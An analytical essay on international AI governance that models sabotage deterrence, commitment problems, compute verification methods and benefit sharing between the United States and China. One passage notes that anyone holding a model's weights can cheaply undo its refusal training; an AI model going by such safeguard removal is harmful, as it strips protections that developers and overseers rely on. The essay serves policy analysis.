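Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way "to detect and deny violations". The multiplication explains why rivals need both. The detection threshold depends on the prize. If winning the race brought 70 units instead of 95, because the loser could still defend itself, a 67% chance of detection would be enough with reliable sabotage. But if sabotage worked only half the time, a state caught cheating would still expect 55 units.

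### Leaving data centres exposed

This supports MAIM's advice against hardening data centres, at least for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues base that advice on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that neither could escape retaliation. They propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres, partly because even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

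The advice matters most just after states sign an agreement. Inspectors will be inexperienced and nobody will have tested the other penalties, so the threat of sabotage may be all that keeps states complying. A state that buries its data centres at that point weakens the deal, even if it only wants protection from terrorists. The parties would do better to agree on a replacement for sabotage, see it work, and only then permit bunkers.

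A state that promises not to harden itself against sabotage might break that promise when it gets stronger. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted missile defences. Bunkers take long enough to dig that a rival could respond. Better software security is a harder case, because AI systems that repaired their own networks could end cyber sabotage without anyone breaking a rule.

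Exposed facilities also tempt an attacker. Fearon has a condition for this too. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning a war if it attacks first, $p_s$ its chance if B does, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the costs of war as shares of the prize. No peaceful settlement can enforce itself when

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B.$$

In the example, suppose a complying state launches a surprise attack. With probability $a$, it wrecks the rival's AI projects and ability to hit back, then wins the race and gets 95. Otherwise, the rival sabotages it in return and it gets 40. The state does better by attacking when $95a + 40(1-a)$ is more than 50, so $a$ only has to exceed about 18%.

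States could reduce this danger by leaving their data centres exposed while protecting the cyber units, spies and missiles that could disable a rival's. During the Cold War, the superpowers similarly left their cities open to attack but hid the submarines they would use to retaliate. Protecting cyber units would be difficult if they came to depend on AI running in the exposed data centres, since one attack might then disable both. A routine software update can also cut off a state's access to a rival's network.

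Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first, he found none who thought this advantage made peace impossible. He thought such advantages mainly leave diplomats fewer possible bargains. That would still make agreement harder for negotiators who already have to settle inspections and the sharing of benefits.

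### When both sides fear losing control

The example assumes that a state which wins the race stays in control of what it has built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A pause delays the contest without ending it. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and ruins both countries. A safe win is worth 1, and ruin is a loss of $C$ on the same scale. The paper also varies how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the rivals are, and how uncertain the technology is.

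When rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if $C$ is below about 1.6. If $C$ is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause too. More uncertainty about the technology lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8, as does reducing the winner's advantage by 30%.

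The result changes if one state has a long lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It will pause, even against a racing rival, once $C$ passes about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard won't pause until $C$ reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. So the laggard may need to bind itself more than the leader does, and American negotiators could reasonably argue for inspecting China at least as closely as the United States.

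Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that polls, expert statements and new safety institutes since 2023 suggest the perceived danger is rising. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Its model shows when states would want to pause together, but it includes neither inspectors nor sabotage and doesn't show how either state would know that the other had paused.

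*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In that model, the expected size of a disaster has no effect on when a state deploys its AGI. Waiting doesn't make catastrophe less likely, because the rival can still deploy, so fear gives a state no reason to wait. The two models can be reconciled because fear of losing control restrains a state only if its own restraint changes the outcome, which usually requires some assurance that the rival is restraining itself too.

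Adding this danger to the 100-unit example makes cheating less attractive. If a won race has a 15% chance of ending in ruin, valued at zero for everyone, the cheat's expected prize falls from 95 to about 81, and the detection rate inspectors need falls from 82% to 75%. If ruin counts as minus 100, the needed rate falls to 61%. But if hardened facilities make sabotage fail half the time, a caught cheat still expects about 60 in the milder case and 53 in the worse one, so fear of AI would not make up for the weaker sabotage.

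### Making the promise hold

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to destroy their sovereignty. They identify two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leaders who make a promise may also change their minds or lose office before the time comes to keep it.

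They build a signalling game around these obstacles. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B doesn't. A makes a gesture, B decides whether to attack, and if B holds back, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A pledge stops an aggressive A only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Spending money beforehand doesn't prove good intentions, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid an attack until it was ready to dominate. Kydd advises states to make gestures that involve some sacrifice, but when the gain from dominance is this large, the sacrifice has to reduce what the state could do later.

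The game is deliberately pessimistic, since A is certain to gain its advantage unless B attacks. Real rivals would be less sure. If B saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would then get it, and a 50% chance that A would then abuse it, B would put the risk of abuse at one in eight. A modest reassurance might then be enough to stop B from starting a war.

**Small reciprocal stages.** States can divide an agreement into steps so that cheating never gains much at once. Suppose cheating at one stage would gain a state 55 units instead of 95. The chance of detection times the chance that sabotage works ($q \times r$) then needs to be only 33% for the state to comply, so even sabotage that works half the time will deter if detection reaches 67%. Fearon found something similar in disputes over strategic territory. War occurs only if even the smallest possible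 transfer of land would abruptly change the military odds, because otherwise the states can keep adjusting the balance piece by piece. The method works well for chips, because each side could register a tenth of its stock at a time, but poorly for an intelligence recursion that moves from ordinary AI to superintelligence in a few weeks. A state can also comply at every small stage and then cheat at one where the gain is large.

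**Mutual vulnerability.** Leaving facilities exposed is cheap, and states can start with it because their facilities are roughly that exposed already. It also affects $r$ directly. But peace would still depend on threats, and no government will want to stay exposed for decades. It seems best as a temporary measure while the parties build something else.

**Automatic penalties.** Patell and Guest imagine a mechanism that cuts the power to important military data centres as soon as sensors detect that their owner has launched a first strike. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked on the same principle. Fearon pointed out that B wouldn't need to attack today if A believed that B would fight later, but by then B will be weaker and would rather give in. An automatic penalty addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on B's willingness to fight.

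The penalty does have to work against a state that may be winning. Suppose, in the example, that cheating is detected 90% of the time and sabotage works half the time. A penalty of 22.5 units every time a state is caught would make compliance worthwhile. If a state whose cheating survives the sabotage can also escape the penalty, the required penalty doubles to 45, almost everything the deal is worth to that state. Large penalties also make false alarms more dangerous, and a rival could forge the evidence that triggers them. Governments will therefore want a way to stop the mechanism, and a cheating state will try to use it.

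**Domestic law and ratification.** A treaty that two-thirds of the US Senate has approved is better evidence of lasting support than a president's word. It is still weak protection, as the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

They suggest that Congress tighten its control over the use of force, but it would have to tighten it a great deal. Presidents must report military action within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves, but the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" of the kind the law covers. A reform bill of 2014 would have applied to combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed cyberweapons might involve no soldiers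 and last only a few hours, so the bill might not have covered it. For covert action, a president can limit notice to eight members of Congress, or give it late with an explanation. China's legislature does not constrain the Communist Party's leaders, so a Chinese law would reassure Washington even less than an American law would reassure Beijing.

Delaney's idea of writing the promise into the AI itself would not bind a determined government for long. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

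**Joint control of key facilities.** Fearon observed that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes the reason to attack it. In the 18th and 19th centuries, powers that acquired territory sometimes let their rivals take some too. For AI, Patell and Guest see promise in housing many of a country's chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control. The country's companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the country broke its word. Unlike money in a foreign account, the chips would not have to be returned on a fixed date, after which the owner would be free to cheat.

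A shared shutdown may be the best remedy for the hardening problem because it can replace sabotage. If both states can switch off a data centre, its owner can protect it against missiles and terrorists without lowering $r$. But the arrangement covers only chips that the parties know about, and an owner might copy its best models to a secret site, or seize the facility, before the other side could act. It would also require an American government to put part of its most valuable industry under foreign control, which Patell and Guest consider very unlikely today.

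**Third-party guarantors.** Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but have no sheriff. A great power can enforce an agreement between smaller countries, but nobody can enforce one between the United States and China. Other countries could still hold chips or money for them, or withhold supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could stop deliveries to a violator. However, it has already restricted sales to China under American pressure, so Beijing would be unlikely to regard it as neutral. Such guarantors are useful only while the violator needs what they hold or supply, and a state with a stock of chips and a superintelligence might no longer need it.

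### The promise not to attack a state that complies

The state making the threats also has a commitment problem. Patell and Guest recall the point by Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of deterrence, that a threat works only alongside a credible promise not to carry it out if the other side cooperates. If a government expects sabotage whatever it does, it may as well cheat. In the example, a complying state that is certain to suffer sabotage gets 40, the same as if it cheated and failed.

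The effect is stronger if the rival might use the pause to cripple a complying state and then win the race. Let $z$ be the chance of this betrayal, which would leave the victim with 5. Compliance is now worth $50 - 45z$, and with fully reliable sabotage the detection rate needed becomes

$$q \ge \frac{45 + 45z}{55}.$$

A 10% chance of betrayal raises the required detection rate from 82% to 90%. If the chance of betrayal is above about 22%, no detection rate is enough. More frightening threats can therefore weaken an agreement if they also persuade the target that the attack will come anyway. Iran has good reason to believe this, because its enemies bombed it twice during negotiations.

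Covert sabotage makes the promise particularly hard to believe. Training runs often disappoint without any sabotage, so Washington couldn't easily prove that it had played no part in a Chinese failure. A threat may deter even when nobody knows who would carry it out, but an assurance has to come from a known party, and its recipient has to be able to tell whether that party has kept it.

A threatening state could make its promise more believable by publishing a list of inspected sites that it will not attack, and accepting a penalty if investigators trace an attack on one of them to its agencies. It could also require notice to more members of its legislature before any covert operation against a foreign AI project. Patell and Guest propose this change to American law for other reasons. A record of restraint should also help, since Cebul and colleagues (2021), whom Patell and Guest cite,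 found that it makes reassurance more credible, but neither Washington nor Beijing could point to much of one in cyberspace.

Inspectors might provide some assurance just by being there. If American officials worked inside a Chinese data centre every day, a missile strike on it would kill Americans. Their presence would do nothing to prevent a cyberattack and would not bind Russia or any other country outside the agreement.

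## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets or targets?

Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre obeys an agreement will probably also learn where its power lines run, how its networks connect and who its important staff are, all of which would be useful to a saboteur. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

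Their model implies that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. An honest state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time and lose nothing. In practice, the things inspectors want to see are usually close to other secrets.

In Iraq, weapons inspections could also expose how Saddam Hussein was protected. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had put its own people into the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as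 evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this inference helped bring about the 2003 war.

The same trade-off affected which weapons the great powers could limit between the world wars. They capped battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never armies or air forces, partly because those limits would have required inspections and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. The INF Treaty of 1987 avoided this problem by using a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

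### Why threats of sabotage make it worse

Under MAIM, a state knows that a foreign inspector's government has considered attacking it and has probably made plans to do so, whereas most states can only guess whether such a government might attack. Iran gave much the same reason in 2026 for keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites.

The 100-unit example used earlier makes the difficulty more precise. In that example, an agreement needed at least an 82% chance of detecting a cheat, and a state would launch a surprise attack if it had more than an 18% chance of crippling its rival. Suppose spies alone detect 60% of cheating. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, measure how intrusive inspections are, and let $a_0$ be the chance that a surprise attack would succeed without them. If full inspections would add 40 points to the detection rate and 20 points to the attacker's chances, the agreement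 needs

$$0.6 + 0.4x \ge 0.82 \quad\text{and}\quad a_0 + 0.2x \le 0.18.$$

To meet the detection requirement, $x$ must be at least 0.55. If $a_0$ is 5%, $x$ can go up to 0.65, so a deal is barely possible. If years of preparing sabotage have raised $a_0$ to 10%, $x$ can't exceed 0.40, and no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

However, a sabotage-deterrence regime needs data centres to stay exposed to attack, so the secrets that most need protecting are those about the forces that would respond to one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, advises states not to put AI facilities beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Keeping them apart seems sensible and costs little if builders do it from the start.

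### What the checks must establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the developer described it?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do something else?
- Are there large groups of chips that nobody has declared?

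A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, the system would catch about 40% of determined cheats. So a new verification method helps only if it raises the lowest detection rate.

The RAND paper covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It identifies six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the networks between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions. Both surveys date from July 2025. In April 2026, Harack (2026) still wrote in *AI Verification* that new tools "could" make AI governance credible without exposing secrets, which suggests that most of the work remained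 to be done.

### Watching from outside

Satellite images and electricity records give a rough idea of a data centre's size. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. But a thousand H100s need only 1.4 megawatts, a little more than a thousand American homes, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. On the assumptions used earlier, they could finish a training run at the limit set by MIRI's draft treaty in under two weeks.

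A state could also build underground, disguise a data centre as a factory, generate its own power, or spread its chips over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to better methods. They point out that evasion can also expose a state. For example, only a few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and their employees might talk.

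Intelligence agencies can learn much more, but a government that catches a cheat through spying may be unable to prove the violation to others without revealing its sources. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying could give reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

None of these methods requires the watched state to expose anything new. That is a great advantage, and most Cold War agreements limited only what each side could observe without inspectors. But these methods favour closed societies. The United States has more AI companies to watch and a freer press than China, so American negotiators would probably want inspections more than Chinese ones would, just as they wanted them more than Soviet negotiators did.

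### Counting and locating chips

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could keep records of each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors would ask to see a random sample. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors ask for $n$ of them, the chance of discovering the problem is roughly

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Inspectors can catch a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample, but they need a much larger sample to catch a small diversion. Suppose a state registers a million chips and secretly moves 10,000. Inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the state moves only 1,000, that chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need to ask for about 3,000 to bring it back to 95%.

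It can't detect chips that never entered the register. These include chips from a secret factory, chips that states lost track of before the agreement, and perhaps gaming cards. Harack and colleagues consider the best gaming cards nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Smuggling shows how incomplete ordinary sales records are. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Manufacturers' records could support a register now, but the United States and China have no joint one.

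A rival could also use a register of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk but note that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a listed missile base would have left the submarines free to retaliate, whereas an attack on a few listed data centres might destroy most of the value of a country's AI programme.

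Location checks would show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. If the reply takes time $t$ to come back and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}vt.$$

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. A cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the cheat would have to extract the chip's key and use it on a nearby machine. The cheat could also disconnect the chip, so a missing reply would have to trigger an inspection.

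The location check is accurate enough to tell one country from another. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do this. The check exposes little about a commercial chip, but armed forces may not want anyone to know even which region their chips are in. The check also arouses suspicion of the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied the allegation.

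Harack and colleagues suggest almost the opposite arrangement for military computing. Inspectors would examine a data centre built into shipping containers, seal monitoring equipment inside and let the owner move it somewhere secret. The inspectors could then check what the chips were doing without knowing their location. This would address the fear of attack, but it is hardly compatible with MAIM, because a rival would need to find the containers to sabotage them. Before adopting this arrangement, states would need some other way to stop a violation.

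### Visits to data centres

Inspectors on site can compare the chips with the register, look for hidden rooms, and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved equipment. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants during construction, and AI inspectors could do the same with data centres. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with what AI verification would need, one mechanism at a time.

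These visits require little new technology. Governments would mainly have to hire and train the inspectors, so a small programme could probably start within months of an agreement. But a rack of H100s looks the same to an inspector whether it is running a customer service chatbot or training a banned model. The owner can also hide undeclared chips at a site that inspectors don't know about.

Visits probably give a saboteur more practical help than any other method. Someone who walks through a data centre learns where the cooling pumps and transformers are, and which doors have guards. Escorts can keep inspectors away from some of this, much as they have in nuclear inspections. States could also agree that inspectors will visit only the computing halls and receive no plans of the power supply, since they would learn little about compliance from the pumps and transformers.

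### Finding out what the chips compute

Small devices on the cables between servers could record a random sample of the traffic. Inspectors would compare the recordings with the work the owner declared, and a large secret training run should show up as traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. The best version would tap every connection between chips, but this would require redesigning proprietary hardware. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

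Other sensors could measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. If a data centre uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, it may be doing something else as well. But these measurements are imprecise. A 5% error in a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them. On the earlier assumptions, that many could finish a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft in less than two and a half days. Such sensors are therefore better suited to an agreement that can tolerate small violations.

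The devices are also a security risk. Network traffic can include the model, and a device attached to thousands of servers is an ideal place to hide a worm like Stuxnet. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of devices. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder to steal data through them or send a command to all of them at once. I expect every security agency would require at least these precautions.

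Inspectors could test whether the declared work was real by re-running samples of it. While a model trains, its developer would record a digital fingerprint of the code, the data and each stage of the result. The fingerprints don't reveal this material, but the developer can't change it later without spoiling the match. Inspectors would then choose some stages at random and repeat them in a neutral data centre that both states had helped to build and guard. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. If a developer had faked 5% of the stages, inspectors who repeated 60 of them would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one fake.

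Repeating a stage won't necessarily expose a fake training record, because researchers have found ways to forge records that pass simple tests. Even a genuine record doesn't prove that the developer did nothing else, so inspectors would still need power or network data. A leak from the neutral data centre would be disastrous for the developer, and the two governments would have to agree on where to put it. Nothing on this scale exists, although the UK AI Security Institute has run a small pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

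The two surveys differ somewhat on timing. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps "several months" of focused work, but that serious preparation must begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. Baker and colleagues give no date and list several unsolved technical problems. The longer estimate seems safer, since the system might need millions of devices and each side's hackers would first have to try to break them.

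### Relying on the chips themselves

Chips could keep their own records. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved basic software, which could log each job and sign the log with a key that the owner can't read. Another feature, confidential computing, lets inspectors test a model without seeing it and without the developer seeing the test. In principle, these features give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work while exposing the least information.

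Some leading chips already have these features, which makes Harack and colleagues hopeful about introducing them quickly. Baker and colleagues expect the present versions to fail against a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Baker and colleagues' caution is more convincing, because a great power would own the chips and have physical access to them and years to experiment.

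New chips could be more secure, but it would take several years to design them and make enough to matter. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to believe that an American design contained no hidden functions, and inspectors can't examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Putting existing servers in sealed cases would be a cheaper start, and a broken seal would at least show that somebody had tampered with the hardware.

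Engineers could go further and make chips that stop working unless they receive regular approval. The verification system could then be used to shut chips down, but if one government controlled the approvals, it could use them for sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to agree before anyone can shut chips down.

### Asking the staff

Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a banned project, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people, but only 18% with 20 carefully chosen people.

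A violator would therefore keep its team small, loyal and under surveillance. Inspectors could respond by meeting employees regularly in private, asking only agreed questions, and offering rewards and protection to anyone who reported cheating. It is hard to be confident that this would work in China, where employees would have good reason to fear for their families, or in a secret American military programme.

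Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new hardware, so states could start them quickly. They could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, since the people who open a sealed server or alter a chip design could report it. But employees know valuable secrets, and a foreign government could use the interviews to recruit spies. A list of essential researchers could also make them targets for assassination, as Iran's nuclear scientists have been.

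Automation will weaken this method, because a company whose AI systems do most of its research can break the rules with fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require the AI systems to refuse work that breaks the rules and to report it. A developer could remove that behaviour, but at least one person would have to do so and might report the removal.

### What chip counting misses

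Even a perfect count of chips would leave large gaps.

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple what a given set of chips can do each year. At that rate, a hidden 1% of today's chips would be worth 3% of them next year, 27% in three years, and all of them in a little over four years. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can keep any particular AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread. That is a reasonable way to deal with misuse by terrorists, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks no defence would work against a misaligned superintelligence.

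**Distributed training.** Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do so with little loss of efficiency. A cheater could then split a banned run into a thousand jobs that each looked harmless. At declared sites, inspectors could test small jobs at random, since they would need to find only one piece of the larger run. At undeclared sites, they would depend on chip records and informants, because no single building would stand out.

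Further training can improve an existing model without a conspicuous run, and today's reasoning models also do better when they compute for longer before answering. To detect these gains, inspectors would have to monitor how developers use models, which means looking at much more commercial work and many more customers' data.

A model with a trillion parameters can fit into about a terabyte, which a pocket-sized drive can hold. A state that steals one avoids the training run, and the owner may never notice. Running millions of copies still takes many chips, so a chip register would limit what the thief could do, but it would not stop a small team from using a few copies to design a weapon.

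Some proposals would have states delete models that are too dangerous to keep. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, the IAEA could compare the country's remaining uranium with records of how much it had made. Inspectors can't do the same for a model, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A developer could delete every known copy in front of them and still have a hidden one. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data.

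The best remedy works only for future models. If developers encrypted a model from the start of training, and only monitored chips could decrypt it, destroying the keys might be almost as good as deleting the model. For models that already exist, a cautious government would have to assume that its rival had kept a copy and rely on controlling the chips that could run it.

### A workable order

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* still calls for government support to build the tools, which suggests that this effort has hardly begun. States can introduce other checks in the meantime. The times below are the two surveys' estimates, or rougher guesses where the surveys give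 none.

| Measures | Consent needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data, intelligence | None | Already in use |
| Domestic chip registers, lists of large sites | Each state acts at home, then exchanges records | Months |
| Location checks, interviews, first site visits | Limited access | Months to a year |
| Power and network monitors, neutral data centre | Regular access to computing halls | At least a year, perhaps several |
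| New chips with secure records | Chipmakers and both governments | Several years |

A sabotage-deterrence regime would be most useful before states consent to verification. Each state would already have spies and analysts studying its rival's AI projects, and their knowledge would make a false declaration riskier. But the regime would also start making verification harder during this period, because a state that expects sabotage has reason to scatter its chips and falsify its records. Governments should use this time to develop their own monitoring devices and try to defeat them, which doesn't require a rival's permission. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Such opportunities may not last long enough for governments to develop the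 devices from scratch.

When states exchange lists of sites, fear of a mistaken attack gives honest governments a reason to be accurate, but it also makes them reluctant to list anything a rival hasn't already found. They could start with data centres clearly visible to satellites and promise not to attack any site on the list, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear facilities. A state would then have a reason to declare smaller sites too, because listing them would bring them under the same promise.

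Sabotage would do the most damage once inspectors arrive, because an attack on a site they had just visited would probably end the visits, even if they had not helped the attackers. Iran restricted the IAEA after sabotage in 2021. Spies could still tell inspectors where to look, but the two governments would need to suspend sabotage at declared sites before the first visit. They could still threaten to sabotage hidden sites, since inspectors would not have access to those anyway.

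Monitoring devices require even more restraint in sabotage, because a government that has spent years putting malicious code into its rival's computers will struggle to persuade that rival to install its equipment. Making the devices jointly would help, as would delaying inspections until the commercial secrets in the work had lost some of their value. But the delay also slows the detection of violations. If an intelligence recursion takes ten months, checking work six months late leaves only four months to decide and respond. During this stage, the threat of sabotage would still be useful in case the devices failed. States could give up the threat once secure chips or a shared off switch had proved reliable.

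The limit also has to suit the checks available. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made secret mechanised armies easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at an enormous economic cost. Governments face a milder version of this choice with AI. Satellites and power meters might be enough to confirm that a country had shut down its largest data centres. To confirm that a busy data centre was not running a recursion, inspectors would need to know a great deal about its code. MAIM's narrow ban is easier for governments to accept because it permits so much AI, but that also makes it among the hardest limits to verify. An early agreement might have to restrict more than either government would like, and then permit more as monitoring improved.

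## Can shared benefits make restraint worth accepting?

If an early agreement closed data centres or put inspectors in them, its members would lose money and perhaps power. Benefit sharing could make up for some of that loss. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as any effort to speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. Many people who call for benefit sharing want to help poor countries. In an agreement between rivals, it has the narrower purpose of making a state prefer keeping the deal to breaking it or staying out.

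### Who would have to be paid

The United States would give up its lead in AI, and nobody else has better AI to offer in return. Its reward would have to be something else, such as larger markets for its companies, help in keeping chips away from terrorists, or a rival that also stops. Dennis and colleagues note that the US government already promotes American AI abroad to win customers and limit Chinese influence. Those customers are valuable, but someone who thinks superintelligence is two years away would value it much more. China could add concessions outside AI, such as dependable exports of rare-earth metals.

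China would give up the chance to catch up. Cheap subscriptions to American models wouldn't compensate for that, and might make things worse if Chinese companies stopped building their own. Dennis and colleagues write about "technological self-determination", a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without undue foreign control. They have poorer countries in mind, but Beijing presumably wants the same thing. Advanced chips, the machines that make them, or a real say in a joint project would come closer to providing it, but these are also the benefits that would help China most if it later decided to cheat.

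Most countries were never racing to build advanced AI, so they would give up little at first. But the agreement depends on them not hosting hidden data centres or reselling chips, and it would stop them from building advanced AI later. They mainly want growth. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access.

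*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technology this important, including people who did nothing to create it. Its grounds include human rights, the luck of where people are born, and the fact that inventors everywhere build on knowledge accumulated by others. This claim is hard to reconcile with trading benefits for restraint. If poor countries are already owed a share, a government that withholds it until they sign a treaty is denying them something they are entitled to. Governments could partly avoid this problem by giving away basic medical and educational tools unconditionally and bargaining only with chips and the most advanced services.

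### What could be shared

The table gives rough judgements, based largely on Dennis and colleagues' analysis.

| Benefit | Cost to the giver | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used through an online service | Moderate running costs | Low to medium, if the provider monitors use | Access can end the same day |
| Models that anyone can download | Small once the model exists | High for the most capable models | Nobody can recall them |
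| Rented computing power | High while chips are scarce | Medium | Access can end the same day |
| Delivered chips | High | High without monitoring | The chips stay |
| Income | High, and unpopular at home | Low, though money buys chips | Future payments stop |
| Training and technology | Varies | Low for crop research, high for AI training methods | Nobody can unteach it |
| A joint project | Very high | High if members' scientists see everything | A member can be locked out but keeps what it learned |

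An online service suits an agreement best because the provider can see what customers ask for and refuse some of it. A downloaded model is more useful to a country that fears being cut off, but it gives the provider no leverage because the provider can't take it back. AI companies might need to be able to withdraw what they share, unlike Volvo when it let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

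Rented computing power is also easy to withdraw, and the provider can look for the pattern of a large training run. But a country needs skilled people, data and electricity to use the computing power, so a year of it for free may be worth very little to a government that has none of these.

Sharing income avoids the technical dangers and lets each country choose what to buy, but it is also the promise that rich countries are most likely to break. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies would make this promise before they became enormously profitable, when it is much easier to make. OpenAI began with a similar commitment, a cap on investors' returns, but was reportedly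 planning to drop it by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote.

Unlike a subscription, a joint project gives a follower some control over what happens next. The *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposal would create one by treaty, with a governance mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among members. Its researchers would have to pass security checks, so a member might receive benefits such as medicines without having its own scientists working on the project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a more modest collaborative that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. This would be easier to set up, but it would do little for China, which can already make such systems.

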